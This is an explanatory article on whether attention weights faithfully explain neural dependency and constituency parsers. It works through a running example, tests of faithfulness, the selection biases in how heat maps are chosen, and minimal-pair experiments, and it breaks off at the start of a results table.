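# Can attention weights explain what a neural parser uses?

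## How a neural parser uses attention, and what counts as an explanation

Parsing means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, such as which noun is the subject of the verb and which word an adjective describes. A neural parser does this with a neural network, a chain of numerical functions that researchers tune on sentences that linguists have annotated by hand. Many neural parsers use attention, a component that gives each word a weight between 0 and 1 each time the parser makes a decision. Researchers plot these weights as heat maps, with darker cells for larger weights, and often interpret the dark cells as marking the words that caused the decision. Whether that is justified depends on where the parser uses the weights, what else affects the decision, and what counts as an explanation.

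### Building a tree one action at a time

A transition-based parser reads a sentence from left to right and builds the tree by choosing a sequence of actions. It keeps words it has not yet read in a buffer, which some papers call the queue, and words or phrases it has read and is still working on in a stack. An arc links a word to its syntactic head, the word that governs it, as a noun governs its adjective. The parser's configuration at a given step consists of the contents of the buffer and stack and the arcs built so far.

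Liu and Zhang (2017), in *Encoder-Decoder Shift-Reduce Syntactic Parsing*, describe a parser with attention that follows the arc-standard rules. These allow three types of action. SHIFT moves the front word of the buffer to the top of the stack. LEFT-ARC makes the top word on the stack the syntactic head of the word just beneath it, and takes that lower word off the stack. RIGHT-ARC makes the lower word the syntactic head and takes the top word off. Each arc also gets a label for the grammatical relation, such as nsubj for a subject or amod for an adjective that modifies a noun. Their example sentence, "Tom likes red tomatoes.", takes nine actions:

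| Step | Action | Stack afterwards | Buffer afterwards | New arc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | (empty) | Tom likes red tomatoes . | |
| 1 | SHIFT | Tom | likes red tomatoes . | |
| 2 | SHIFT | Tom likes | red tomatoes . | |
| 3 | LEFT-ARC(nsubj) | likes | red tomatoes . | likes → Tom |
| 4 | SHIFT | likes red | tomatoes . | |
| 5 | SHIFT | likes red tomatoes | . | |
| 6 | LEFT-ARC(amod) | likes tomatoes | . | tomatoes → red |
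| 7 | RIGHT-ARC(dobj) | likes | . | likes → tomatoes |
| 8 | SHIFT | likes . | (empty) | |
| 9 | RIGHT-ARC(punct) | likes | (empty) | likes → . |

Parsing a sentence of n tokens takes n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1 actions. Each token, including the full stop, needs one SHIFT to put it on the stack, and each token except the one that remains on the stack at the end needs one arc to remove it. This sentence has 5 tokens, so it takes 9 actions.

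The running example is the parser's state just before step 6. The stack holds "likes", "red" and "tomatoes", the buffer holds only the full stop, and "Tom" has already been attached to "likes" and removed from the stack. The right action is LEFT-ARC(amod). RIGHT-ARC would make the adjective the syntactic head of the noun. SHIFT would empty the buffer and put the full stop on top of "tomatoes", so one of those two would then have to become the syntactic head of the other. Dyer, Ballesteros and colleagues (2015) explain in *Transition-Based Dependency Parsing with Stack Long Short-Term Memory* that arc-standard parsing works from the bottom up. A word must receive all its dependents before it is attached to its own head, because attaching it removes it from the stack. So "red" must be attached to "tomatoes" before "tomatoes" can be attached to "likes".

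Liu and Zhang use the same network to build trees of nested phrases, with different actions. The parser opens a phrase with an action such as NT(NP), for a noun phrase, shifts words into it, and closes it with REDUCE. The example sentence takes eleven actions this way.

Researchers are still developing parsers that use neural summaries of a stack. *Non-binary bottom-up constituency parsing without arity actions* (2026) compares sets of actions inside one such parser. The main alternative is the graph-based parser, which has no stack or buffer. It scores every possible arc and then picks the best tree. *Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum* (2026) calls the design in Dozat and Manning's *Deep Biaffine Attention for Neural Dependency Parsing* (2016) the de facto standard. "Attention" in that title refers to scores for candidate arcs, which are used directly to choose the tree, whereas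 attention weights in the parsers discussed here determine each word vector's share in a mixture.

### What the encoder does to a word

A neural network works on vectors, which are lists of numbers, so Liu and Zhang's parser first turns each word into a vector. This vector combines two representations of the word with one of its part of speech. The vectors then go through the encoder, a pair of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, which go through a sequence and update a running summary at each position). One LSTM goes from left to right and the other from right to left, and the encoder joins their outputs at each position i into a single vector h<sub>i</sub>.

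This is the contextual vector of word i. It sits at the word's position but depends on the whole sentence. Kiperwasser and Goldberg (2016), in *Simple and Accurate Dependency Parsing Using Bidirectional LSTM Feature Representations*, describe it as the word together with an "infinite" window around it. They note that it captures nothing in particular before training, and that training makes the encoder extract whatever helps the parser. The encoder doesn't have to keep information about "red" at the position of "red". If it helps the parser, training can make the vector for "tomatoes" show that the word is a noun with an adjective in front of it.

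*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measures how much of a contextual vector comes from neighbouring words in BERT, a widely used encoder with twelve layers. It calculates how sensitive each contextual vector is to small changes in each input word and expresses the result as a share of the total, which may be called gradient impact. The median share of the word at the vector's own position fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 10.7% after the last. That word was still the largest single contributor in most cases, and a simple linear map, followed by a search for the nearest input vector, recovered the right word for 93% of the last layer's vectors. So a contextual vector can still be recognisable as the vector of "red" when most of what shapes it comes from other words. BERT is not a parser, and its exact percentages do not carry over to a two-layer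 LSTM encoder, but a bidirectional LSTM is also designed to mix information from neighbouring words.

### Score, softmax, weighted sum

Attention of this type goes back to machine translation, where Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced it so that a program would not have to squeeze a long sentence into one vector. Liu and Zhang treat parsing as translation from words into actions and take the mechanism over. The part of their network that produces the actions, the decoder, keeps a vector s<sub>j</sub> that it updates at every action j. To choose action j it first scores each contextual vector against the previous decoder state:

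$$\beta_i = U^{\top}\tanh\left(W_{att}[h_i; s_{j-1}] + b_{att}\right)$$

The square brackets join two vectors end to end, and U, W<sub>att</sub> and b<sub>att</sub> are numbers that training sets. The scores can be any size. The softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(\beta_i)}{\sum_k \exp(\beta_k)}$$

Finally the weights set each vector's share in a sum:

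$$h_{att} = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

With made-up scores of 0 for "Tom", 1 for "likes", 2 for "red" and 3 for "tomatoes" in the running example, the exponentials are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Dividing each by their total, 31.19, gives weights of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. The network passes on a single vector, in which the contextual vector of "tomatoes" has 64% of the weight. A heat map of this sum would show only the four weights.

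"Tom" left the stack at step 3 but is still in what Liu and Zhang call the stack segment. This segment runs from the first word of the sentence to the word on top of the stack, so it includes every word already removed from the stack. The rest of the sentence is the buffer segment. Each segment has its own attention and its own weighted sum, so weights are comparable only within a segment. In the running example, the buffer segment contains only the full stop, and a softmax over one score always returns 1. The full stop therefore has the largest weight at this step, and would have it even if it had no effect on the parser's output.

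Other parsers differ in which words their attention can cover. A Transformer, a network that consists largely of attention layers, runs several attention computations, called attention heads, side by side in each layer. *Transition-based Parsing with Stack-Transformers* (2020) reserves one head for the stack and one for the buffer. It adds minus infinity to the score of any word outside that head's stack or buffer, which makes the word's weight exactly zero, so the stack head could not give "Tom" any weight. The remaining heads can attend to the whole sentence. *Graph-to-Graph Transformer for Transition-based Dependency Parsing* (2019) gives the Transformer the stack and buffer elements themselves as its input sequence. What a heat map "over the stack" covers therefore depends on the parser's design and has to be checked for each parser.

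### The other routes to the decision

The weighted sums do not choose the action alone. In Liu and Zhang's parser the new decoder state is

$$s_j = g\left(W_{dec}[s_{j-1};\, e_{a_{j-1}};\, h_{stack};\, h_{buffer}] + b_{dec}\right)$$

where g is a simple non-linear function, e<sub>a<sub>j−1</sub></sub> is a vector for the previous action, and the last two items in the brackets are the weighted sums for the two segments. A further softmax turns s<sub>j</sub> into a probability for each possible action, and the parser takes the most probable one.

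The current step's attention weights govern only two of the four inputs. The other two are the previous action, which at step 6 is SHIFT, the fifth in the sequence, and the previous decoder state s<sub>5</sub>. That state carries traces of the four actions before SHIFT and of the weighted sums at all five earlier steps. It also depends on a starting state s<sub>0</sub>, which Liu and Zhang copy from the two ends of the encoder and which therefore summarizes the whole sentence. Information about "red" could reach the decision through any of these even if the weight on "red" at step 6 were close to zero.

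The decoder state s<sub>5</sub> helps to set the weights and also feeds directly into the decision. Dark cells on "red" and "tomatoes" might therefore regularly accompany LEFT-ARC(amod) only because both result from the same decoder state.

Liu and Zhang argue that the decoder state and the previous action might together matter a great deal because the history of actions is enough to reconstruct the stack. The running example supports this, since SHIFT, SHIFT, LEFT-ARC, SHIFT, SHIFT can only leave the second, third and fourth words of the sentence on the stack, whatever those words are.

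Two other parsers do not use this kind of attention. Kiperwasser and Goldberg's parser scores actions with a network that takes four contextual vectors, those of the top three words on the stack and the first word in the buffer. In the running example, these would be "likes", "red", "tomatoes" and the full stop. Fixed rules select the vectors, so there are no attention weights to plot. Dyer and colleagues' parser chooses actions using running summaries of the stack, the buffer and the past actions. When it adds an arc, it also computes a new vector for the syntactic head from the head's old vector, the dependent's vector and the relation. The vector for "likes" would therefore be computed partly from the vector for "Tom".

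Parsing accuracy is a separate matter, commonly measured by three scores. *We can still parse using syntactic rules* (2026) defines the unlabelled attachment score (UAS) as the number of tokens given the correct syntactic head, divided by the total number of tokens. The labelled attachment score (LAS) also requires the correct label, so *A Reproducible Universal Dependencies-Style Pipeline for Katharevousa Greek Parliamentary Text* (2026) prefers it for work that depends on the relations. For trees of phrases, the usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the parser's phrases that are in the annotated tree) and recall (the share of the annotated phrases that the parser found). On the standard English test set, Liu and Zhang's parser reached 93.1% UAS, 90.1% LAS and an F1 of 90.5%.

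In one development experiment, they trained a version of the parser that averaged the vectors in each segment, so that every word had the same weight. It reached 91.9% UAS, against 92.4% for the version with learned weights. A version with a single attention over the whole sentence, with no division into stack and buffer, reached only 88.5%. The division seems to have improved accuracy far more than the learned weights did. These scores don't show whether the parser with learned weights relied on them, because a parser trained without them could learn to use the same information some other way.

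### Faithful and plausible

Suppose a heat map for the running example has its darkest cells on "red" and "tomatoes". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. The heat map is plausible, because a linguist would cite the same adjective and noun to justify an amod arc. But it may not be faithful, because the parser could produce the same heat map while choosing LEFT-ARC for another reason. For example, its decoder state might have recorded an adjective and a noun, or the buffer might have held only a full stop, which often means it is time to draw arcs.

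Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations have nothing to do with how the model works. It highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever the model is wrong. People who see these explanations will do better at telling good outputs from bad ones, and may well come to trust the highlighting.

They draw two rules from this that matter for parsers. The first is that human judgement cannot test whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell by looking whether it matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The second is that human annotation cannot test faithfulness either. If the parser had wrongly chosen RIGHT-ARC in the running example, that choice would need explaining just as much, and a faithful explanation might cite words that no linguist would pick.

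Not everyone keeps faithfulness separate from plausibility. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) starts with a definition of faithfulness much like Jacovi and Goldberg's, but makes it precise by supposing an oracle that sorts words into relevant and irrelevant as a human reader would. This makes plausibility part of what the paper calls faithfulness. It is therefore worth checking how any paper on attention uses the two terms before adopting its conclusion.

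Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a large network will be faithful without exception. An explanation is simpler than the thing it explains, so it loses information, and that loss will matter for some input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. In a parser, for example, heat maps might be a fair guide to LEFT-ARC decisions but a poor one to SHIFT decisions.

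### Three claims in one picture

Readers may take a heat map of the running example as support for any of three claims. The mixing claim is that the parser combined these vectors in these proportions. The dependence claim is that the decision depended on these words. The uniqueness claim is that no other weighting would have given the same decision. These claims differ considerably in strength, and a reader can move from one to another without noticing.

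No experiment could refute the mixing claim, because the numbers in the heat map are by definition the coefficients in the sum. But the claim is about vectors, and a heat map labels each weight with a word. As Tutek and Šnajder put it, the weight pertains to the word in context. Bahdanau and colleagues moved from vectors to words in the paper that introduced the mechanism. They first describe a weight as reflecting the importance of an encoder vector, and a few pages later read their heat maps as showing which positions in the source sentence mattered more.

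The dependence claim needs evidence from outside the picture. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, separates the support that attention gives a source from the influence the source has on the prediction, and it is influence that the claim is about. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, explain why the weights cannot establish it alone. They belong to one point in the computation, and by then the vectors may already have mixed in information from other words. Bastings and Filippova recommend methods that follow the whole path from the input words to the output. One such method takes the gradient of the output with respect to a word's input vector, and so measures how far a tiny change in that word would move the output. Another is erasure, which compares the output with and without the word:

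$$f_c(x_{1:n}) - f_c(x_{1:n \mid x_i = 0})$$

Here f<sub>c</sub> is the model's score for the output c, which for a parser would be an action such as LEFT-ARC(amod). The second term is the same score after the experimenter has set the input vector of word i to zero. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) uses erasure to test heat maps by deleting the highest-ranked word and counting how often the model's decision changes. If the ranking is good, the decision should change often.

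Their models classify texts, and deleting a word leaves that task unchanged, but it can change a parser's task. If "red" is deleted from "Tom likes red tomatoes.", there is no amod arc left to draw, so the parser's action will change whether or not it had relied on the word. Setting the word's vector to zero while keeping the stack, the buffer and the past actions is a better test of that reliance. However, the parser then receives an input unlike anything in its training data, and Bastings and Filippova warn that its score may drop for that reason rather than because an important word is missing. Zeroing the attention weight on "red" also differs from zeroing the input word, because the first removes one contextual vector from one sum, while the second removes "red" from every contextual vector and from the decoder state. Only the second tests whether the parser relies on the word.

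To test the uniqueness claim, an experimenter keeps the words fixed and changes the weights. The experimenter can shuffle them, search for a very different set that gives the same output, or train a second model to match the first one's outputs with other weights. Sometimes arithmetic is enough. If the contextual vectors of "red" and "tomatoes" were identical, any division of their joint weight of 0.88 would give the same sum. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states without qualification that a model's output does not uniquely identify its attention, which is the general finding of this research. The uniqueness claim is even weaker for parsers if "the same decision" means the same action, because a new weighting that lowered the probability of LEFT-ARC(amod) from 0.97 to 0.80 would leave the tree unchanged.

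Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, required that a faithful heat map's weights agree with gradients and erasure, and that different weights change the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that attention may offer an explanation without offering the only one. They are right on the logic, because the existence of another weighting that also leads to LEFT-ARC(amod) does not show that the actual decision was independent of "red". Weights that are hard to replace can also fail to show which word was decisive. Suppose only the contextual vector of "tomatoes" held the information that an adjective stood before the noun. Moving weight away from "tomatoes" would then change the decision, so the weights would be hard to replace, but the dark cell would be over the noun even though the decisive word was "red".

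## What heat maps of parsers show and how they are made

To draw a heat map of one decision, a researcher runs a trained parser on a sentence, stops at an action and copies out the attention weights that the network computed for it, one for each position. The researcher then matches the weights to the words, sets the words out as stack and buffer, and shades each cell by its weight. The made-up stack weights for the running example (0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64) would produce a strip that darkens from "Tom" to "tomatoes", with a separate, fully black cell for the full stop in the buffer.

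Repeating this for every action gives a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each action. The running example has 5 tokens and 9 actions, so its matrix has 45 cells. If the parser has a single attention distribution over the whole sentence, each column adds up to 1. The rows have no fixed total. A word can stay pale for every action, which a picture of one step would not show.

### The choices behind a picture

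Liu and Zhang's parser computes one weight per word at each action, so anyone drawing a heat map chooses only the sentence and the action. Transformers offer many more weights to choose from. The parser in *Shift-Reduce Task-Oriented Semantic Parsing with Stack-Transformers* (2022) has six layers with four attention heads each, so it produces 24 lists of weights for each action. In *Rethinking Self-Attention*, Mrini, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2019) work on a parser with many heads and complain that the number of heads makes the combined output hard to interpret.

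Averaging the heads' lists of weights gives a single list, but it may match none of the originals. If one head gives "red" 0.9 and "tomatoes" 0.1, and another does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each word.

Work on other kinds of model suggests how much these choices matter. The numbers don't carry over to parsers, but the maps are drawn the same way. *AnswerMap* (2026) takes a model that answers questions about images and compares each layer's attention map with the point in the image that the model gave as its answer. Agreement was best at layer 15 and negative at the last layer, so two researchers could map the same decision from different layers and get opposite impressions. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) looks at an image generator that had misunderstood the word "mouse". A map averaged over the 30 heads most relevant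 to animals covered only the animal mouse, while a map from all the heads covered both objects.

*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) explains how it makes heat maps for a question-answering model. It averages the attention weights over the heads, leaves out the first layer and the last few, rescales the weights within each layer, and then colours the difference between two conditions. Because of the rescaling, the colours show how weight moved among the documents but not how much weight the documents had in total. This is reasonable to plot, but a reader who missed the rescaling would misread the map.

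Sometimes a head is chosen for display because its heat map looks good. *When Geometry Aligns* (2026), a study of image models, shows the first head of a layer because its patterns looked compact and easy to interpret. It is good that the paper discloses this, and the choice may be harmless when the figure only illustrates a method. But such a figure would not be evidence that attention is readable in general, since a head picked for its readability will be readable whatever the other heads are like.

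Whatever the parser's design, someone making a heat map must also choose a sentence and a step to show. One of Liu and Zhang's examples, "The Dow Jones industrials closed at 2569.26 .", has 8 tokens and so takes 15 actions, of which they show two.

### One word at a time

Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, drew a whole matrix for a parser that has no explicit stack or buffer. Their network reads the sentence and then writes the tree as a string of brackets, with the symbol XX in place of each word. With the phrase structure that Liu and Zhang use, "Tom likes red tomatoes." becomes

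(S XX (VP XX (NP XX XX )NP )VP XX )S

This sequence has eleven symbols, each with its own column in the matrix. Writing XX consumes a word, much like SHIFT, and writing a closing bracket serves the same function as REDUCE.

In the matrix that Vinyals and colleagues print, nearly all the weight in each column sits on one word, shown as a dark cell. The dark cell starts at the first word and never moves back. It stays in place while the network outputs brackets and moves to the next word when the network outputs XX. Nobody programmed this behavior. The network's parameters started out random, and training produced something that looks very much like a pointer to the front of a buffer.

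Vinyals and colleagues caution that the parser may be using more than the one word it seems to focus on. They feed the sentence to the encoder backwards, so by the time it reaches position i it has already read every word after i, and the vector there carries information about all of them. In the running example, the encoder reads the full stop, then "tomatoes", then "red", so a dark cell on "red" marks a vector that can summarize "red tomatoes ." as a whole. When the pointer is on the next word to be consumed, the vector under it covers everything the parser has yet to consume. The heat map is therefore as compatible with a broad view of the rest of the sentence as with a narrow focus on one word.

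The vector for "red" holds nothing about the words to its left, because the encoder had not yet reached "Tom" or "likes" when it computed that vector. If the decision depends on "likes" while nearly all the weight is on "red", the information about "likes" must come through the decoder state, which attention heat maps don't show.

Vinyals and colleagues reversed the input for a small gain in accuracy, about 0.2 points of F1 on their development data. Without the reversal, the vector at position i would have summarized the words before i instead of those after it, so the same dark cell would have represented a different part of the sentence.

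Attention did improve their parser's accuracy. Trained on about 40,000 hand-annotated sentences, the network reached an F1 of 88.3 with attention and stayed below 70 without it. But a version without attention reached 90.5 after training on some seven million automatically parsed sentences. Attention is therefore a convenient way to give a network the information it needs, but with enough data the network can get that information without it.

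Vinyals and colleagues mention less orderly examples, which they do not print, in which the model skips words. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deterministic Attention for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing*, measured how often attention is sharp in the same kind of parser. In 91.46% of development set sentences, a single word received more than 90% of the attention in more than 80% of the steps. Sharp attention is therefore common, but this count does not show whether the dark cell was on the next word to be consumed, or whether it moved steadily to the right.

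The matrices that Ma and colleagues print suggest that attention often may not move through a sentence in order. In a sentence of well over 40 words, the dark cells are scattered, and the last word never gets a substantial weight. Ma and colleagues see this disorder as a weakness of ordinary attention on long sentences. Vinyals and colleagues chose a sentence with orderly attention to illustrate what their parser had learned, while Ma and colleagues chose sentences with disorderly attention to explain why they wanted to replace it. Both choices make sense in their papers, but they don't show which pattern is more common.

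Accuracy offers some indirect evidence, because it should fall noticeably with sentence length if disordered attention regularly caused mistakes in long sentences. Vinyals and colleagues report that their parser's F1 was only 0.7 points lower on sentences of up to 70 words than on sentences of up to 30, against 1.7 points for a version without attention. However, that parser was trained on about 11 million sentences, and one trained on the small hand-annotated set may well lose more accuracy on long sentences.

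### Five decisions with causal captions

Liu and Zhang show single decisions instead of a full matrix, and they split the words into stack and buffer. Two of the five cases in their figure come from the dependency parser and use the sentence about the Dow Jones. The other three come from the version that builds phrases and use a sentence that begins "Traders said most of their major institutional investors".

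| Case | Action | Words singled out in the stack | Words singled out in the buffer | Wording of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | SHIFT | Jones | industrials | "dominates" the prediction |
| (b) | LEFT-ARC | The | closed | "contribute more" to the prediction |
| (c) | NT(SBAR), which opens a subordinate clause | said | | "determines" the prediction |
| (d) | REDUCE | | of | "suggests" completing the phrase |
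| (e) | SHIFT | their major institutional | investors | the stack words "need" the buffer word |

Only "contribute more" could describe a weighted sum. "Dominates" and "determines" are dependence claims, because they imply that the parser would have acted differently, or at least less confidently, if the words had been different. Liu and Zhang support these claims only with the shading. They did not test them by changing "Jones" or "said".

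Case (c) makes the boldest claim of the five, and grammar alone casts doubt on it. In English, "said" can take a noun phrase, as in "Traders said nothing", as well as a clause, so the word cannot by itself determine that a clause should be opened. The parser may still have used the contextual vector at "said", which also carries information from the words after it. If so, the dark cell would correctly mark the vector the parser used, but the deciding information would have come from later words. The caption also leaves out the buffer, whose weights add up to 1 at every step and whose weighted sum enters the same decoder state as the sum for the stack.

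Case (b) has a simpler problem. Liu and Zhang write that "The" is on top of the stack when the parser draws an arc from "industrials" to "The". By their own definition, LEFT-ARC makes the top word the syntactic head of the word beneath it, so "industrials" must be on top. Going through the actions gives the same result. Four SHIFTs put "The", "Dow", "Jones" and "industrials" on the stack. Two LEFT-ARCs attach "Jones" and then "Dow" to "industrials" and remove them from the stack. That leaves "The" at the bottom and "industrials" on top, and the figure shows the next action, the third LEFT-ARC.

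In the next paragraph, Liu and Zhang cite the same case as evidence that words at the bottom of the stack can influence a decision. This fits "The" but contradicts the earlier description, since a word can't be at both ends of a stack of two. The version they published in a 2017 conference's proceedings also has both statements. Probably "The" did have the dark cell and "top" is a slip. But Liu and Zhang give no numbers for the weights, so the text alone doesn't rule out that they meant "industrials".

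The slip matters less than how easy it is to miss. A reader could explain a dark cell over "The" by saying that the parser attended to the determiner it was about to attach, and a dark cell over "industrials" by saying that it attended to the noun about to receive a dependent. Both explanations sound sensible, and a reader who would accept either has not learned much from where the dark cell is.

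### What separate attention does to the shading

Liu, Zhu and Shi (2018), in *Improving Sequence-to-Sequence Constituency Parsing*, describe Liu and Zhang's design as two probability distributions, one for each part of the sentence. Within one segment, the ratio of two weights depends only on the two words' scores:

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_k} = \exp(\beta_i - \beta_k)$$

If word i is in the stack segment and word k is in the buffer segment, another factor comes in:

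$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_k} = \exp(\beta_i - \beta_k)\,\frac{Z_{buffer}}{Z_{stack}}$$

Here Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores in a segment. Two words with the same score can therefore have very different shades if Z is much larger in one word's segment than in the other's.

The length of the segments alone can produce such a difference. In case (a), the stack segment has three words and the buffer segment has five tokens, so uniform weights would be 0.33 for each stack word and 0.20 for each buffer token. "Jones" would look clearly darker than "industrials" although both had exactly an average share. After the parser has shifted t of n tokens, the average weight is 1/t in the stack segment, which falls as the parse goes on, and 1/(n − t) in the buffer segment, which rises. Once the parser has shifted seven of the eight tokens, the averages are 0.14 and 1. These changes in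 the average would make the buffer darker and the stack paler in heat maps of successive steps, which a reader might mistake for the parser giving more attention to the upcoming tokens.

In the running example, this trend ends when only the full stop is left in the buffer. After the last SHIFT, the buffer is empty, so there are no weights to draw.

Multiplying each weight by the number of words in its segment would correct for length, so that 1 always meant an average share. But the two segments still wouldn't be comparable in their effect on the decision, because the decoder multiplies their weighted sums by different blocks of the matrix W<sub>dec</sub>, and training can give one block far more influence than the other. A pale stack word could therefore affect the decision more than a black buffer word. The separate stack and buffer heads of a Stack-Transformer have the same problem.

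The stack segment also keeps words that have left the stack. In case (b), "Dow" and "Jones" still share the weight with "The" and "industrials". Near the end of a parse, such words can outnumber those still on the stack. Just before step 9 of the running example, the stack holds only "likes" and the full stop, while the stack segment holds all five tokens. If the weights were equal, a picture showing only the two tokens still on the stack would leave out 60% of the total weight.

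Liu and Zhang count this as a strength. Earlier parsers relied on hand-designed features, which often included the dependents of words on the stack. They think the attention learned to use similar information without instruction, over a wider range of words. They may be right that this information is useful, because the dependents a noun already has help indicate whether it is complete. But a heat map of this segment then shows everything read so far, so it is misleading to call it a picture of the stack.

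The parser in *Stack-based Multi-layer Attention for Transition-based Dependency Parsing* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) avoids both complications because it gives removed words a weight of zero and uses one softmax over stack and buffer words. But it has three layers of attention, so anyone drawing a heat map must again choose which to show.

### What a chosen example can support

A single heat map can refute a general claim about where the weights lie. For example, one sentence in which the dark cell skips a word disproves the claim that it always moves one word to the right. A heat map can also reveal a fault that accuracy scores don't show. Ma and colleagues could see that the final full stop of one sentence never received much weight, so the weighted sums for that sentence contained very little of the full stop's vector.

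The heat map alone doesn't show whether this fault caused the parser's error. Ma and colleagues point out that the vector at the full stop encodes the whole sentence and would have helped the parser label the root of the tree, which it wrongly labelled as a noun phrase. They say the missing weight caused the error. That is possible, but the full stop could also have gone unweighted in many sentences that the parser labelled correctly, and they don't report how often that happened.

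Another of their examples shows how wrong such an inference can go. The parser failed to close the noun phrase "the fiscal year just ended" before a comma. At that step, "ended" had a weight of 0.9996, leaving at most 0.0004 for the comma. Ma and colleagues conclude that the parser ignored the comma, which marked the end of the phrase. But the comma comes directly after "ended". An encoder that reads the sentence backwards, like the one Vinyals and colleagues used, can therefore carry information about the comma into the vector for "ended", as can a bidirectional encoder. The parser may have had that information and still failed to close the phrase.

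A heat map can still suggest ideas to test without proof that it shows what the parser uses. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues that an interpretability method can provide an intuition, which researchers then turn into a hypothesis and test by other means. Ma and colleagues did something close to this. They saw that attention missed the words at the edges of phrases, so they built a parser that always uses the vectors at those edges, together with the first and last words of the sentence. F1 rose from 86.5 to 88.6 for a single model. The result fits their hypothesis, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the edge vectors, because the new parser also replaced each single-number weight with a matrix, which gave it much more capacity. F1 unexpectedly fell to 88.2 when they added the syntactic heads of the phrases, which linguistic tradition considers highly informative.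 Similarly, Kamigaito, Hayashi and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Attention for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituency Parsing*, found that parsers trained to attend to the left edge, the right edge or the syntactic head of a phrase did about equally well.

Examples are weakest as evidence of how often a pattern occurs. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* warns that visual inspection can lead to cherry-picking, which may be unintentional. An author with room for five pictures will naturally print clear ones. The standard English test set has 2,416 sentences, and even at ten tokens a sentence, that would be about 46,000 dependency actions. Five cases can show what is usual only if the authors drew them at random, and even then only roughly. Liu and Zhang do not say how they chose their examples.

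Counting over many examples can show whether the pattern in one heat map is typical, as Ma and colleagues' figure of 91.46% did for sharpness, but it cannot show that the parser's choice depends on the heavily weighted words. Even if "Jones" and "industrials" had the darkest cells in every SHIFT of this kind, the dark cells and the action might both come from the same decoder state. To test for dependence, Liu and Zhang would have had to replace "Jones" with another word, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the parser still chose SHIFT.

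## Testing attention with pairs of nearly identical sentences

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) calls such pairs the most common way to test what language models know about syntax. BLiMP, a popular collection, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. In *Dynamic Feature Selection with Attention in Incremental Parsing*, Kohita, Noji and Matsumoto (2018) applied a similar method to a parser with attention. They wrote pairs in which one or two words determine the structure, then checked both the parser's trees and its attention weights.

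### A parser with a separate vector for each word

Kohita and colleagues started from the feed-forward parser that Chen and Manning (2014) described in *A Fast and Accurate Dependency Parser using Neural Networks*. Its network computes each decision from the current configuration alone, without carrying over state from earlier actions. It reads 18 fixed positions: the top three words on the stack, the first three in the buffer, and twelve slots for words already attached beneath the top two stack words. An empty slot holds a special NULL token.

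Each word has an embedding, a vector that the parser looks up in a table and that is the same wherever the word occurs. The network joins the 18 embeddings into one long vector x and multiplies it by a matrix W. Kohita and colleagues observe that W splits into 18 blocks, one for each position, so the product is a plain sum:

$$Wx = \sum_i W_i x_i = \sum_i c_i$$

Here c<sub>i</sub> is what position i contributes to the next layer. Chen and Manning's parser adds the contributions up as they are, while Kohita and colleagues give each one a weight:

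$$h = \sum_i a_i c_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(\sigma(q \cdot c_i))}{\sum_k \exp(\sigma(q \cdot c_k))}$$

The vector q is learned in training, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Words, part-of-speech tags and arc labels each have their own q and weights.

In this parser, the weight on "Monday" multiplies a vector computed only from "Monday" and its position. The weight can therefore be attributed to one word more clearly than a weight on a contextual vector can. Kohita and colleagues cite the independence of their embeddings as one reason for keeping an older design.

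The separation isn't complete. Part-of-speech tags come from an annotator or a tagging program that has seen the whole sentence, so a word's tag can carry information about its neighbours. The parser also receives a 32-number summary of each word's spelling. Kohita and colleagues do not apply attention to this summary, so "Monday" could influence the action through its spelling even if its attention weight were zero.

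Attention made the parser slightly more accurate. Kohita and colleagues trained it with and without attention on 63 treebanks (collections of sentences with annotated trees) in 45 languages. With attention, average LAS rose from 79.65 to 80.18 on the development sets and from 70.06 to 70.79 on the test sets. On the main English treebank, the test score rose from 74.65 to 75.06. Test scores rose on 57 of the 63 treebanks, which would be very unlikely if attention made no difference. The parser did much worse with attention on some small treebanks. For Kazakh, for example, the development score fell from 37.08 to 22.47.

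### Monday and the balcony

The first test set has 14 pairs. One is "John on Monday introduces advisors" and "John on a balcony introduces advisors". In the first sentence, "Monday" gives the time of the introduction, so its syntactic head is "introduces", and grammarians call it an oblique. In the second, "balcony" is meant to modify "John".

The parser has to choose between SHIFT and RIGHT-ARC when "Monday" is on top of the stack, "John" is beneath it, and "introduces" is next in the buffer. "On" is already attached to "Monday". RIGHT-ARC would wrongly attach "Monday" to "John", so the correct choice is SHIFT, which moves the verb onto the stack. In the balcony sentence, RIGHT-ARC is correct.

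Kohita and colleagues counted a sentence as correct only if its whole parse tree was correct. They ran the test once with gold tags, which are correct by construction, and once with tags predicted by UDPipe, a widely used program that tags and parses text. They also tested UDPipe's own parser for comparison.

| Parser | Oblique, gold tags | Modifier, gold tags | Oblique, predicted tags | Modifier, predicted tags |
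|---|---|---|---|---|
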